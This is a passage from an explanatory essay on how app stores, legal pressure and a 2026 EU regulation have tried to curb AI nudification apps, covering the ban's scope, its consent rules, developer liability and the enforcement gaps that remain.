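Companies' own rules did not stop it either. Apple and Google prohibit such apps in their stores, but Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 apps capable of nudification, and could download dozens of them even with parental controls on. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, though many of those may have been for other features. The stores miss such apps partly because developers disguise them. Gangwar (2026),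 in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as innocent tools and revealed their real purpose only after installation.

Legal pressure achieved a little more. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that an attorney for San Francisco sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps in July. Apple removed several apps after legal action, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). The Tech Transparency Project published its findings three months later, so the problem remained.

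Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the ban to global outrage earlier that year over nudes that people had made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok. Public disapproval led lawmakers to act, although it hadn't persuaded the developers to. The ban was in force less than a year after the outrage, which is quick for a law covering 27 countries but still a long wait for someone whose picture is already circulating.

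People can condemn nudification without defining it exactly, but lawmakers had to decide what it covers. The table summarises the main answers in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which material does the ban cover? | Lifelike pictures, videos or recordings that expose a recognisable person's intimate parts or show the person in a sexually explicit act |
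| What counts as consent? | The person must agree freely and explicitly to that particular use, and know what they are agreeing to |
| When does a developer break the law? | If the system is meant for this, or if this is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards |
| When does a user break the law? | Only if they use the system for this purpose, not if it produces such a picture by accident |
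| May people edit a real intimate picture? | Yes, under this ban, if they don't expose more of the body or change the sexual activity |

The same regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, where consent is irrelevant.

Some of these answers, such as the list of intimate parts, are close to fixed rules. Others are standards, such as the requirement that safeguards be "reasonable and adequate". Regulators and courts will have to decide case by case which safeguards qualify, and their decisions will change as the technology does. Developers can meet this standard by training a model to refuse such requests or by filtering its output, so the law works partly through design, in Lessig's sense.

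The ban covers less than most people disapprove of. It doesn't cover cartoons, or a realistic fake of a classmate in underwear with the intimate parts covered. Such a fake can still humiliate the classmate, and other laws may apply, but much of the response will fall to the school and the other students. The lawmakers deliberately left out some of the harm, which they justify as a way to protect freedom of expression.

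The ban also covers individual users less than its name suggests, because it mainly targets the companies that supply the tools. The AI Act, which the regulation amends, doesn't treat people as users in the legal sense when they act in a purely personal capacity. A teenager who makes a fake nude at home can therefore be held liable only under national criminal law, if at all.

Those companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026). Yet NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. One day is far too short to judge the ban, but the deterrence formula suggests that the difficulty will be making obscure companies abroad pay,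 since the sites themselves are easy to find.

The Commission has therefore also turned to companies it can reach. As the ban took effect, the Commission demanded that Apple, Google and Meta explain how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). These companies have European customers they want to keep, whereas an anonymous developer may be able to ignore the EU much as Frank Ellis ignored his neighbours.
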